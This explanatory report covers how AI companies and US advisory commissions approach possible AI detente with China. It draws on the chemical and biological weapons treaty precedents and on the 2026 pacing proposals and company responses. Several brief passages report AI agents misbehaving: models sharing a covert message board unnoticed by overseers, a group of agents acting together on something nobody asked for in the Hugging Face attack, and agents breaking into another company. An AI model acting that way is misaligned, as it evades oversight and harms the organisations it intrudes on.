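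A commission report on data followed in August, and the annual report came out on 18 November 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) counted 30 recommendations and named AI, chips and data security as the main subjects. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers Taiwan, undersea competition, China's use of data and the "AI tech stack", the layers of chips, models and applications that make up an AI system.

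### What membership can and cannot show

Anyone with a seat on a commission had an opportunity to influence its advice, but the advice might have been the same without them. To show that commercial interests changed it, an investigator would need drafts, emails, or a vote in which members with a commercial stake outnumbered the rest. The unanimous votes don't establish this, because academics and former officials supported the same recommendations as the executives.

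The emails that EPIC won in court come closest to this kind of evidence. One exchange concerned a footnote in the NSCAI's interim report that sharply criticised Europe's main data protection law, which large technology companies had long found burdensome. Those emails might have shown whether a company executive had asked for the criticism, but the commission blacked out the correspondents' names.

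Recommendations that went against members' interests also help show whether those interests shaped the commissions' advice. The NSCAI warned that the growing dominance of a few companies in AI could stifle competition, although Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that critics had in mind. It also proposed independent auditing and risk assessments for the government's AI systems, which would have made those systems slower and more expensive to sell. But EPIC complained that the commission proposed no firm legal limits on what AI could do, so these concessions would have cost the companies little.

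The clearest case at the USCC is a proposal to end tax breaks on investments in Chinese companies that the US government had blacklisted. The tax breaks included the favourable treatment of carried interest, the share of a fund's profits that goes to its managers. Investment firms with such holdings would have paid more tax, but an investor like Helberg, who wanted Americans to invest less in China, might have welcomed the change.

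The two commissions are evidence against a simple theory of capture, in which more industry members produce more hostile advice. The NSCAI had five current or recent technology executives and wanted talks with China, joint rules for military encounters and research on verification. The USCC had far fewer members from the industry and wanted a race. The comparison is rough because the commissions had different tasks and the USCC wrote its proposal after ChatGPT had made AGI seem much closer. Commercial interest is easier to see in the NSCAI's advice on government purchases than in its advice on China.

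The USCC's reputation may now be weakening its evidence. In July 2026 Kuiken led its first delegation to China in seven years and complained afterwards that he had not got many of the meetings he wanted, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网. Denis Simon, who studies Chinese technology, said in the same article that Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. Chinese officials therefore see little benefit, and some risk, in letting technology executives speak frankly to it.

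## How other industries acted when arms limits were negotiated

No AI company has yet had to decide whether to accept a treaty limit on what it may build. American chemical and drug companies faced a similar decision in the 1990s, when governments wanted international inspectors to check ordinary factories for signs of weapons production. The main chemical trade association helped shape the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied the Senate to approve it. The drug industry resisted routine inspections under a proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States rejected the protocol in 2001.

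### The chemical industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, bans making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. Its inspectors visit civilian factories because many of the ingredients also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, can be made into mustard agent in one step, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress of how the treaty would affect American companies.

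The industry had opposed an earlier ban, the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibited the use of poison gas in war. American companies that had made the gas during the First World War lobbied successfully against Senate ratification. Attitudes changed during the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced companies that military work could badly damage their image.

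In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned most U.S. chemical production capacity, began to support a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons. The industry no longer made chemical weapons, so it had no military sales to protect. It expected to get a better treaty by joining the talks than by waiting for the result. Opposing a ban on poison gas would also have looked terrible.

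The association set up a group of senior executives from ten companies that met American officials regularly. In June 1991 it and its foreign counterparts asked for more inspections than the negotiators had planned. The draft mainly covered plants that made dual-use chemicals, most of them in Western countries. The companies proposed random inspections of any plant in the world that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients. Each plant would seldom be inspected, but competitors everywhere would face the same rules. The US government liked the idea until it realised that inspectors might reach some of its own sensitive military sites. It then pushed for a narrower rule.

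The companies' main worry was industrial espionage. To measure the risk, the government held a trial inspection at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana. The inspection team included a Monsanto engineer who did not know the plant and had orders to act as a spy. He looked around and read records for two and a half days, and learned enough about the production process to save a competitor significant time and money. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be a worst case, because he had no inspection work to do and his hosts watched him less closely than they watched the others.

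Industry experts helped write protections into the treaty. A company may cover sensitive equipment and ask inspectors to analyse samples on site, testing only for the presence of listed chemicals. Governments can reject inspectors they distrust. The study concluded that inspections would add only slightly to the spying the industry already suffered, since a competitor could more easily bribe an employee. Early experience supported this. *Arms Control* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the first seven American companies to receive inspectors had generally been able to protect their secrets.

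The treaty also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out. The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2007) described these restrictions as mainly a penalty to make countries join. By early 1997, 70 countries had ratified the treaty, but the United States had not. *Business backs the CWC*, by the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, reports that Fred Webber, the association's president, warned the Senate that American companies could lose "hundreds of millions" of dollars in foreign sales. The industry exported about $60 billion a year, so even a loss of $900 million would have been about 1.5 per cent of its exports. The penalty also came too late to explain why the association had supported a ban since 1978, though it gave companies a reason to press the Senate to act quickly in 1997.

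Opponents of the treaty offered less flattering explanations for the industry's support. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* raised the prospect of larger chemical sales to countries like Iran. This had some basis, since the Office of Technology Assessment had predicted that the treaty might eventually loosen export controls between members, giving the industry a strong incentive to support it. But a Commerce Department official testified in 1997 that the treaty would not require looser controls on Iran or Libya. Webber told the same hearing that he was "outraged" by the suggestion, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997).

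Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, argued that large companies could cope with the treaty's paperwork and that it would keep smaller competitors out. Critics now make much the same argument about AI safety rules and the leading labs. Webber replied that a third of his members had annual sales below $100 million. He also said that only about 200 American plants would face both reporting and inspection, and that his members owned most of them. The companies lobbying for the treaty would therefore carry much of its burden.

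The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997 (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification*, 1997). The treaty took effect five days later.

### The drug industry and the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. In 1995 governments began negotiating a supplementary protocol to add them. Countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories. Inspectors would visit some of these at random, make "clarification visits" to settle questions about a declaration, and investigate a site if another country alleged a violation.

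American drug and biotechnology companies accepted declarations and investigations of alleged violations but opposed the other visits, according to Seachrist, a reporter for the trade publication BioWorld. The heads of three trade associations called clarification visits "low-threshold challenge inspections" that would endanger research and business operations, in a statement quoted in *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol*, slides by a Commerce Department official (Brown, 2021). The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) also warned in 1998 of harm to companies' reputations and higher medicine prices, according to BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*.

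PhRMA and the main biotechnology association had both endorsed the chemical treaty, so they did not object to international inspections as such. One reason they responded differently to biological inspections is that inspectors can learn much less by measuring biological material. Nuclear and chemical inspectors compare the quantities at a site with the quantities a country has declared. But Brown points out that an *E. coli* bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram and can divide every 15 minutes. With unlimited food, one cell would become about a trillion in ten hours, weighing roughly a gram. An inspector would therefore have to examine the strains, equipment and records, which often contain a company's secrets.

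Those secrets were also worth more. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a new drug in the 1980s took an average of 12 years and $194 million to bring to market, compared with about ten years and $25 million for a new pesticide. The companies had also become warier after the State Department badly handled a 1994 visit by Russian officials to a Pfizer plant in Indiana under a separate agreement.

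The United States rejected the draft biological weapons protocol on 25 July 2001. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001), the chief American negotiator said no change to the draft could make it work. He said the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and inspectors would see only a small, almost random sample of them. He also said visits would put trade secrets and research on defences against biological attack at risk, and he objected to other countries' demands for looser export controls.

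Industry's concerns were thus one reason among several, and the evidence suggests they were not decisive. In *Allergic Reaction*, published shortly before the rejection, Rosenberg, a scientist who supported the protocol, wrote that officials had encouraged companies' criticism and used it as a "shield" for their own objections. By then the draft exempted most drug factories from declaration and let the host country control what visitors saw, and the American trade associations were avoiding a public position on it. European drug companies, some of them part of the same multinationals, had cooperated with governments that wanted the protocol. This suggests the American companies might have cooperated too if the US government had pressed them.

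A conference paper, *The Relationship Between Scientists, Industry and US Chemical and Biological Weapons Policy* (2007), likewise concluded that the drug and biotechnology industry played a "minor role" in the rejection. The companies did influence it indirectly, because their demands to control inspectors' access helped to weaken the draft, and Washington then cited that weakness as a reason to reject it. But American officials had also weakened the draft for their own reasons, including to protect biodefence laboratories.

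The two industries also differed in how much practical testing preceded the decision. According to Rosenberg, other countries told the negotiators about 12 trial visits and had found each time that companies could protect their secrets, but the United States reported none. Brown describes an American trial at a government-owned site, where the visitors learned only a little confidential information. But they found it "almost impossible" to establish that nobody was doing illegal work there, and grew more suspicious of the areas they could not enter. A chemical company can let inspectors test for a banned substance without explaining its production process, but a biological laboratory that hides its process may also be hiding the evidence that its work is legal.

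Drug industry experts later tried to follow the chemical companies' example. CSIS, a Washington think tank, brought together more than a dozen of the industry's senior scientists and managers to plan their own trial inspections (CSIS, 2004).

### Defence contracts and votes in Congress

Makers of strategic weapons, such as long-range missiles and bombers, have a much larger stake in arms limits than drug or chemical companies did. Their contracts also pay wages in many states and districts, so a member of Congress might support a weapon to protect local jobs. Most studies of congressional votes on foreign and defence policy have found that ideology matters more than local economic interests, but *Economic interests and congressional voting on security issues* argues that researchers have defined those interests too narrowly, by counting only the benefits of military contracts and ignoring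 what a district gains or loses from the wider aims of security policy. A district that exports to China, for example, has a stake in détente even if no defence contractor works there. Measures of ideology can also mislead, because researchers often calculate them from members' past votes. If contracts influenced those votes, some of the contracts' effect will look like ideology.

Public opinion can also influence votes on defence. *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making* (Bartels, 1991) compares House members' votes on the defence budget in 1981, at the start of Reagan's military build-up, with their constituents' views on military spending. The views came from a 1980 survey of voters in 108 congressional districts. Bartels estimated that public demand for more spending added almost $17 billion, or about 10 per cent, to the Pentagon's budget for the following year. The survey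 reached only about a dozen people in each district, so it was a rough measure of local opinion. It also cannot show where the opinion came from, and companies that publicise a foreign threat may help to create it.

Campaign contributions are even harder to interpret. Suppose a missile maker gives money only to the 50 senators who already support its missile. Every recipient will vote for the missile and most other senators may vote against it, even though the money changed nobody's mind. Studies of votes also miss earlier influence, such as when a company helps draft a treaty's definitions. The chemical industry had much of its influence at that stage.

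### When companies accept limits

The chemical and drug cases suggest that companies are more likely to accept arms limits when they earn little from what the treaty forbids, their rivals face the same rules, inspectors can work without learning their secrets, and staying out of the treaty would hurt their business. Two cases cannot show how much each condition matters. Earning little from the banned weapons is not enough by itself, because the drug companies earned nothing from biological weapons and still resisted inspections.

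Equal rules would matter more to a frontier lab than to Anduril. Chinese drone makers do not compete with Anduril for Pentagon contracts, so it would lose few sales if China broke an agreement on military AI, although the Pentagon would have good reason to worry. A rule against autonomous attacks would instead help Anduril's American rivals that sell piloted aircraft. A lab does compete with Chinese developers, whose models some American companies already use, so the labs that proposed a slowdown in 2026 asked for rules that would bind all their competitors.

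How much a lab would have to reveal would depend on what the treaty limited. Inspectors could enforce a cap on computing power by counting chips and measuring electricity use, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. To check how a lab trained a model, they might need to see its code and methods, which would be like a drug company showing visitors its production line. The finished model is a set of computer files, so a thief could copy that too. A trial like the one at Monsanto, with an engineer from another lab playing the spy, would be a cheap way to find out how much inspectors could learn.

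The Pentagon would probably refuse to let inspectors into a weapons maker such as Anduril, even if the company were willing. In the chemical weapons talks, military secrets were a much greater problem for negotiators than trade secrets, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The NSCAI similarly thought that no army would let foreigners read the code inside its weapons.

An agreement between only the United States and China could not copy the chemical treaty's trade penalty, because there would be no agreement if either country stayed out. A treaty with many members could forbid its members to buy AI services from companies in non-member countries or to sell those companies chips. Such bans would quickly hurt the labs, which sell all over the world. Anduril sells mainly to the Pentagon and would lose less, unless allies such as Australia joined and stopped buying its weapons.

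The chemical companies and the AI companies differ most in what they would have to give up. The chemical treaty banned products that the association's members no longer made and left them free to sell almost everything else. A ban on AI-made bioweapons would affect the labs in much the same way. Limits on frontier development would restrict the labs' central product, as if the chemical treaty had limited how fast companies could develop new plastics and medicines. Strict limits on autonomous weapons would put Anduril in a similar position, and it would have more in common with the companies that made poison gas and fought the Geneva Protocol than with their successors in the 1990s. Those successors also had no large investment in the weapons they agreed to ban, whereas Anthropic needs its sales to keep growing to meet its spending commitments.

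## What the companies did when a slowdown and talks were proposed in 2026

In 2026, people inside the AI industry proposed slowing AI development and negotiating with China about it. Most of the large companies took a side, and their responses are the closest thing yet to a direct test of whether they would oppose détente. AI companies have not yet faced anything as definite as the draft treaty that chemical companies had to accept or fight in the 1990s.

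### From Anthropic's June report to a researcher's resignation

On 4 June Anthropic's research institute published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement. It raised the possibility of a slowdown that rival developers would coordinate and outsiders could verify. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai summarised the report's argument that once AI systems can build their own successors, human researchers no longer limit the pace of progress, and governments may lose their chance to intervene. The analysis also found that the public and the industry had responded less warmly than Anthropic had hoped.

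The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions news, from the same month, that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the NSA for offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. If the news is accurate and China was a target, Anthropic was proposing restraint in building AI while helping the US government use AI against the country whose cooperation a slowdown would need.

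In July more than 1,100 AI workers signed a petition asking the industry and governments to prepare for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the debate then grew more heated as people learned more about the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had shared what amounted to a message board for months, and the company noticed only after the attack.

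On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were gambling with people's lives. His post had 172 million views when *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced it nine days later. Scott Bessent gave the administration's view the day Coxon resigned: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quoted Bessent but still wanted the government to explore pacing with Beijing.

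### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown a large group of AI agents working together on something nobody had asked them to do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

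Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believed that an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the danger. Under his plan for pacing, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He proposed three steps:

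1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

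The second step needs government support because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. In a CBS interview the next day, Amodei said officials would have to be present when the companies discussed how fast to release models, according to 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*. He compared the evaluators to food inspectors. Asked whether inspectors could keep up with AI, he replied that the inspectors could say how fast they were able to work, which might help set the speed limit. He rejected a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would have banned superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years.

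### Who agreed and who did not

Sam Altman had taken a similar position a day before Amodei's essay appeared. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) describes an interview in which he said OpenAI favoured an industry-wide slowdown and hinted that talks with its rivals had already begun. He also said he would be willing to tell investors that putting safety first had cost them money. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that he suggested the two presidents could win the Nobel Peace Prize for an agreement on AI safety.

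Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company, responded to the essay with "Dario is right" and repeated his view that AGI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, according to DoNews' *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳*, a column that expressed surprise that such bitter rivals agreed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported pacing too.

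Three other chief executives disagreed. Sina Finance's *Palantir CEO称暂停AI如同让对手获胜* (2026) reported on 13 September that Alex Karp thought people who wanted a pause were out of touch with reality and in effect proposing to let America's adversaries win. He repeated that he would gladly support a complete pause if the country had no adversaries. Roytburg reported that Mark Zuckerberg told NBC News he did not share the other executives' view of what the industry needed. Jensen Huang, whose company sells chips to nearly all of their companies, also opposed a slowdown.

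Karp was responding to a proposal that Amodei had not made. Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing did not mean halting technical progress, and he treated America's lead as something to protect. They could still disagree about how much of that lead the United States can safely give up to be more cautious, but Karp's remark does not address that question.

Neither government wanted a slowdown. Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and according to Kahn he also attacked Anthropic. The same day Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper good global governance. But Kahn noted that China's top spy had just warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party.

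These rejections make the executives' support harder to interpret. An executive takes little commercial risk by endorsing a limit that neither government will impose. But Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, and siding publicly against the president was riskier than saying nothing because it exposed the company to further retaliation.

### The executives at the Security Council

On 23 September, the day Xi arrived in Washington, the UN Security Council held a session on AI. According to Sina's *Anthropic的CEO：由于安全的缘故，公司将放慢AI的研发进度* (2026), Amodei warned the session by video that badly managed AI could threaten humanity's survival. "No leader, no company, and no nation can manage this alone," he said. He asked governments to start with narrow agreements and build up to a global system of alerts.

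Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Roytburg observed that this undercut the industry's usual argument that competition prevents companies from slowing down.

Both men were therefore asking for something close to the incident channel that Bessent had just proposed to the Chinese. Amodei later praised the channel in writing. This is the clearest case of frontier labs supporting a form of détente that the two governments then adopted, though it is also the form that burdens the labs least.

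Other speakers were more suspicious of the companies' motives. Pakistan's representative warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg took as a reference to American chip controls. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face told the council that he worried less about powerful AI than about a few companies and countries controlling it.

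### Four possible agreements with China

Amodei has discussed four agreements that the US might seek with China: a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, testing of models before release, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a full pause. They differ greatly in what each country would have to reveal.

He was most hopeful about the bioweapons ban, which he presented to the Security Council as an example of a small agreement every country could accept. Neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons, and a ban would not change who leads in AI.

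Pre-release testing would be harder to arrange because each side would have to trust the other's tests or let outsiders run them. American researchers can at least check China's open models after release. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would restrict what a lab does with its own models before anyone else has seen them, so inspectors would need to know which models the lab's researchers were using and for what. Labs in both countries guard that information closely. Amodei warned in September that governments would have to take verification seriously, and that some of his steps might be much harder than others.

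Amodei has been most doubtful about a full pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he would support a pause as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* adds that he questioned whether such an agreement could last. The two statements are compatible if he thinks a global freeze would be acceptable but does not expect one. An executive concedes little by supporting a pause on a condition he thinks nobody can meet.

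### Détente or managed rivalry

Amodei combined these proposals with measures against China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his September essay asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China and to stop smuggling and the rental of chips abroad. He had held this view for years, and Anthropic had restated it in May. The company's *2028* (2026), released the week Trump and Xi agreed to start talking about AI, called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments.

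China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the state-run Global Times that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. State media had their own reasons to quote these critics, but the objection is serious, because Amodei was asking Beijing to accept limits on its AI developers while Washington kept denying them chips.

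Amodei compared the talks he wanted to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the Cold War, Radio France Internationale reported. The comparison partly supports him, because Washington and its allies restricted sales of advanced computers to the Soviet bloc throughout the détente of the 1970s, which shows that export controls and arms limits can coexist. But the first of those agreements, in 1972, froze missile launchers at numbers that left the Soviet Union with more than the United States. Amodei's plan, by contrast, would require China to accept second place unless its labs caught up without American chips, and Salib doubts that any Chinese government would agree to that.

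Amodei replies that a country can risk slowing down when it is ahead, but probably not when a rival is about to overtake it. On this reasoning, chip controls create the time that a slowdown would use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The argument supports a slowdown within the United States better than it supports an agreement with China, because the measures that protect America's lead also give Beijing a reason not to sign.

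Amodei's plan is closer to managed rivalry than to détente. The two countries would keep trying to get ahead, and would agree only on rules to make the competition less dangerous. Parts of the plan, such as the incident channel and the bioweapons ban, would still be détente in the broad sense of an agreed easing of tensions. The plan would not ease trade in chips. Mowshowitz reports that in November Amodei asked Congress to pass three bills on chip controls as part of the annual defence bill.

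Critics have suggested broader approaches. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* accepts Amodei's account of the danger but argues that countries exposed to it should help write the rules. It would give a body wider than any one alliance, working with the United Nations, the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems. The Center for American Progress proposed more modest steps, including an emergency phone line and a joint definition of the threats that would justify a slowdown. Agreeing on that definition in advance would let the two governments prepare for a slowdown without first agreeing that they need one.

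### The second essay

In Part 2, Amodei moved from diplomacy to American law. He proposed that federal legislation should contain at least five things:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models.
3. All frontier labs admit embedded evaluators.
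4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build their successors without human involvement or understanding.
5. The government can require pacing, including by blocking the release, training or internal use of a model that is too dangerous.

For the speed limit, he suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. As an experiment, Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period. It also delayed a large training run by six weeks.

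In *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much difference these measures would make. He works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. His figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About two months | Three and a half to five months |
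| Waiting period of 14 days | About two weeks | About four weeks |
| Six-week delay to one training run | Two to three days until dangerous capabilities arrive | No separate estimate |

The waits set research back only briefly because it continues in the meantime. Suppose a lab develops four better models in a year and waits 14 days before using each one for research. Its researchers can keep working with the previous model, so they lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them, not 56 full days of work. Delaying a training run matters even less if the researchers spend the six weeks improving the method they will use for it.

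Lifland welcomed the waiting periods but thought Amodei's plan fell far short of what was needed. He believes making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so in his view the United States cannot gain enough time by slowing down on its own and will probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing anyway, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

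He and Amodei differ about how long the safety research will take, which largely determines how much each wants from China. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he says little in Part 2 about international coordination. If he is right, an agreement with Beijing would be useful but not essential. A company that holds his view has no strong reason to oppose détente or to give up chip controls to get it.

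### The companies' positions on each form of détente

The table sorts the companies by what their leaders have said, including in earlier years if they said nothing new in 2026.

| Form of détente | In favour | Against | No known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and incident notification | Anthropic, OpenAI | None known | The other seven |
| Bans on particular uses | Anthropic, on bioweapons; Palantir, on AI links to power grids and military networks | None known | The other seven |
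| Limits on military AI | Anthropic, in part | Palantir and Anduril, on autonomous weapons | The other six |
| Testing, speed limits or a pause | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | Nvidia, Palantir, Meta | Anduril; Scale AI, beyond its support for testing in 2025 |
| Easier trade in chips and models | Nvidia | Anthropic | The other seven, though Altman doubts that chip controls work |

Anthropic's support for military limits is partial because it concerns American law. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Amodei wanted to ban domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. Such a ban would leave the Pentagon free to use them abroad.

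Anduril and Scale AI have no known position on the September proposals. Neither company builds frontier models, so they had little reason to join a debate about them. Outsiders can infer almost nothing from their silence about how they would respond to a treaty on autonomous weapons, which nobody proposed to them in 2026. So 2026 provides much more evidence about the labs and Nvidia than about the defence technology firms, which have the most to lose from limits on military AI.

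The companies' business models were a poor guide to their positions on slowing development. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI supported a slowdown even though they stood to lose sales, while Palantir and Meta opposed it even though they stood to lose little directly. Of the seven companies with a known position, only Nvidia took the one its sales would suggest.

The labs may have supported a slowdown because it would bind their competitors too, so each could expect to keep its place. Their leaders also know more than Nvidia's or Palantir's about what the labs' unreleased models can do, and the summer's incidents may have frightened them. Karp's Palantir shares give him an indirect interest in opposing a pause, though he has argued against one since 2023. A company's place in the race explains little, because xAI and Meta both trail the leaders but took opposite sides.

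### What the companies gave up

Statements of support are easy to make, so the companies' actions matter too. Anthropic has done the most. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence. Like the trial inspection at Monsanto's plant, giving outsiders the same access as employees exposes a company's methods. But Anthropic could choose its evaluators, and none of them came from a foreign government.

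Anthropic gave up little with its other measures. Lifland estimates that the delayed training run set dangerous capabilities back by less than a week. The waiting period is an experiment that Anthropic can end whenever it likes. Amodei wrote that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but Mowshowitz finds that it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced to act. One of its larger known sacrifices was refusing Chinese-owned customers, which lost it a few hundred million dollars and was a step away from détente.

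OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model in early September to strengthen its safeguards and check that it met a cybersecurity threshold. A company loses sales during such a delay while its rivals keep selling. But OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to be careful, since its agents had broken into another company that summer. Kahn noted that a watchdog group was also accusing OpenAI of violating California's new AI safety law.

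Altman's promise not to list OpenAI's shares in 2026 is weaker evidence, because he cited safety concerns about the latest models but also hinted that the business was not ready. Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei in public, but neither xAI nor Google DeepMind is known to have delayed anything as a result.

No company offered a concession that depended on China's response. A lab could, for example, have promised to extend its waiting period from 14 days to 90 if Chinese developers accepted the same rule and let outsiders check their compliance. If Beijing refused, the lab could have kept its 14-day period, and the offer would still have been much better evidence of its willingness to accept a joint limit than another essay.

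### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics think the labs want rules because rules would help them. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest members come to control the regulation that should restrain them. Dave Karpf, a scholar who often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, made a version of this charge against Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and was willing to assume that Amodei's concern was genuine. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. He did not think the industry should police itself.

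Amodei's September essay gave critics some support. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". Preserving commercial advantage would benefit the leading company most. The DoNews column made the same point by comparing Amodei with a character in a Jin Yong martial arts novel, the strongest fighter, who wins a dangerous manual and locks it away. The other schools accept the fighter as its guardian partly because he doesn't earn his living by selling it, whereas Amodei earns his by selling AI.

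Compliance costs could also favour large labs. Suppose that evaluators, audits and risk assessments cost every frontier developer $50 million a year. Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026, would spend less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue on them, while a competitor with revenue of $500 million would spend 10 per cent. Amodei's rules are for frontier developers, so most start-ups would be exempt, but one trying to catch up with the leaders would have to pay.

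Other parts of his programme don't fit the charge well. An industry trying to capture its regulators usually wants one weak national law that overrides stricter state laws and protects companies from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes letting companies escape liability merely because they complied with the law. The speed limit would also affect the leaders first, because it applies to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. Competitors could use the weeks of delay to narrow the gap.

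His view of open-weight models is better evidence still, because these models are among Anthropic's cheapest competitors. In a post that news.baeke.info (2026) describes, he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and rejected a ban on their use by American businesses. A ban would have protected Anthropic from Chinese rivals, but he argued that it would not stop terrorists or hackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. He also said that dangerous open models carry a higher risk because nobody can withdraw them after release. A strict testing rule could still keep some open models off the market, and whether it favoured Anthropic would depend on who set the threshold.

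The charge of capture also only partly weakens the case for détente, because a lab that supported an agreement with China for selfish reasons would still have to obey it. In 1997, critics of the American chemical industry said large companies wanted the chemical weapons treaty in order to burden small ones, but the treaty still subjected those large companies to inspection. The greater danger is that the labs would support testing and licensing at home, where the rules might protect them, and lose interest when negotiators asked for something that did not. In December, Amodei listed measures he considered more practical than a global halt, including national regulation, controls on chip exports and limits on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. The last two would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors without restricting its own research.

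## Whether the companies could stop an agreement

A company that opposed an agreement with China could try to stop it by appealing to former colleagues in office, paying lobbyists, or funding election campaigns against politicians who supported it. The AI industry has already tried these methods on domestic AI rules, with mixed results.

### Industry figures in government

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, came from Scale AI. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became under secretary of the Army in September 2025 and oversees how it buys equipment. Sriram Krishnan and David Sacks came to the White House from venture capital, and Jacob Helberg went to the State Department after advising Palantir's chief executive. Vice President JD Vance once worked for one of Peter Thiel's investment firms. Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, spent $15 million backing Vance's 2022 Senate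 campaign, Transformer reported.

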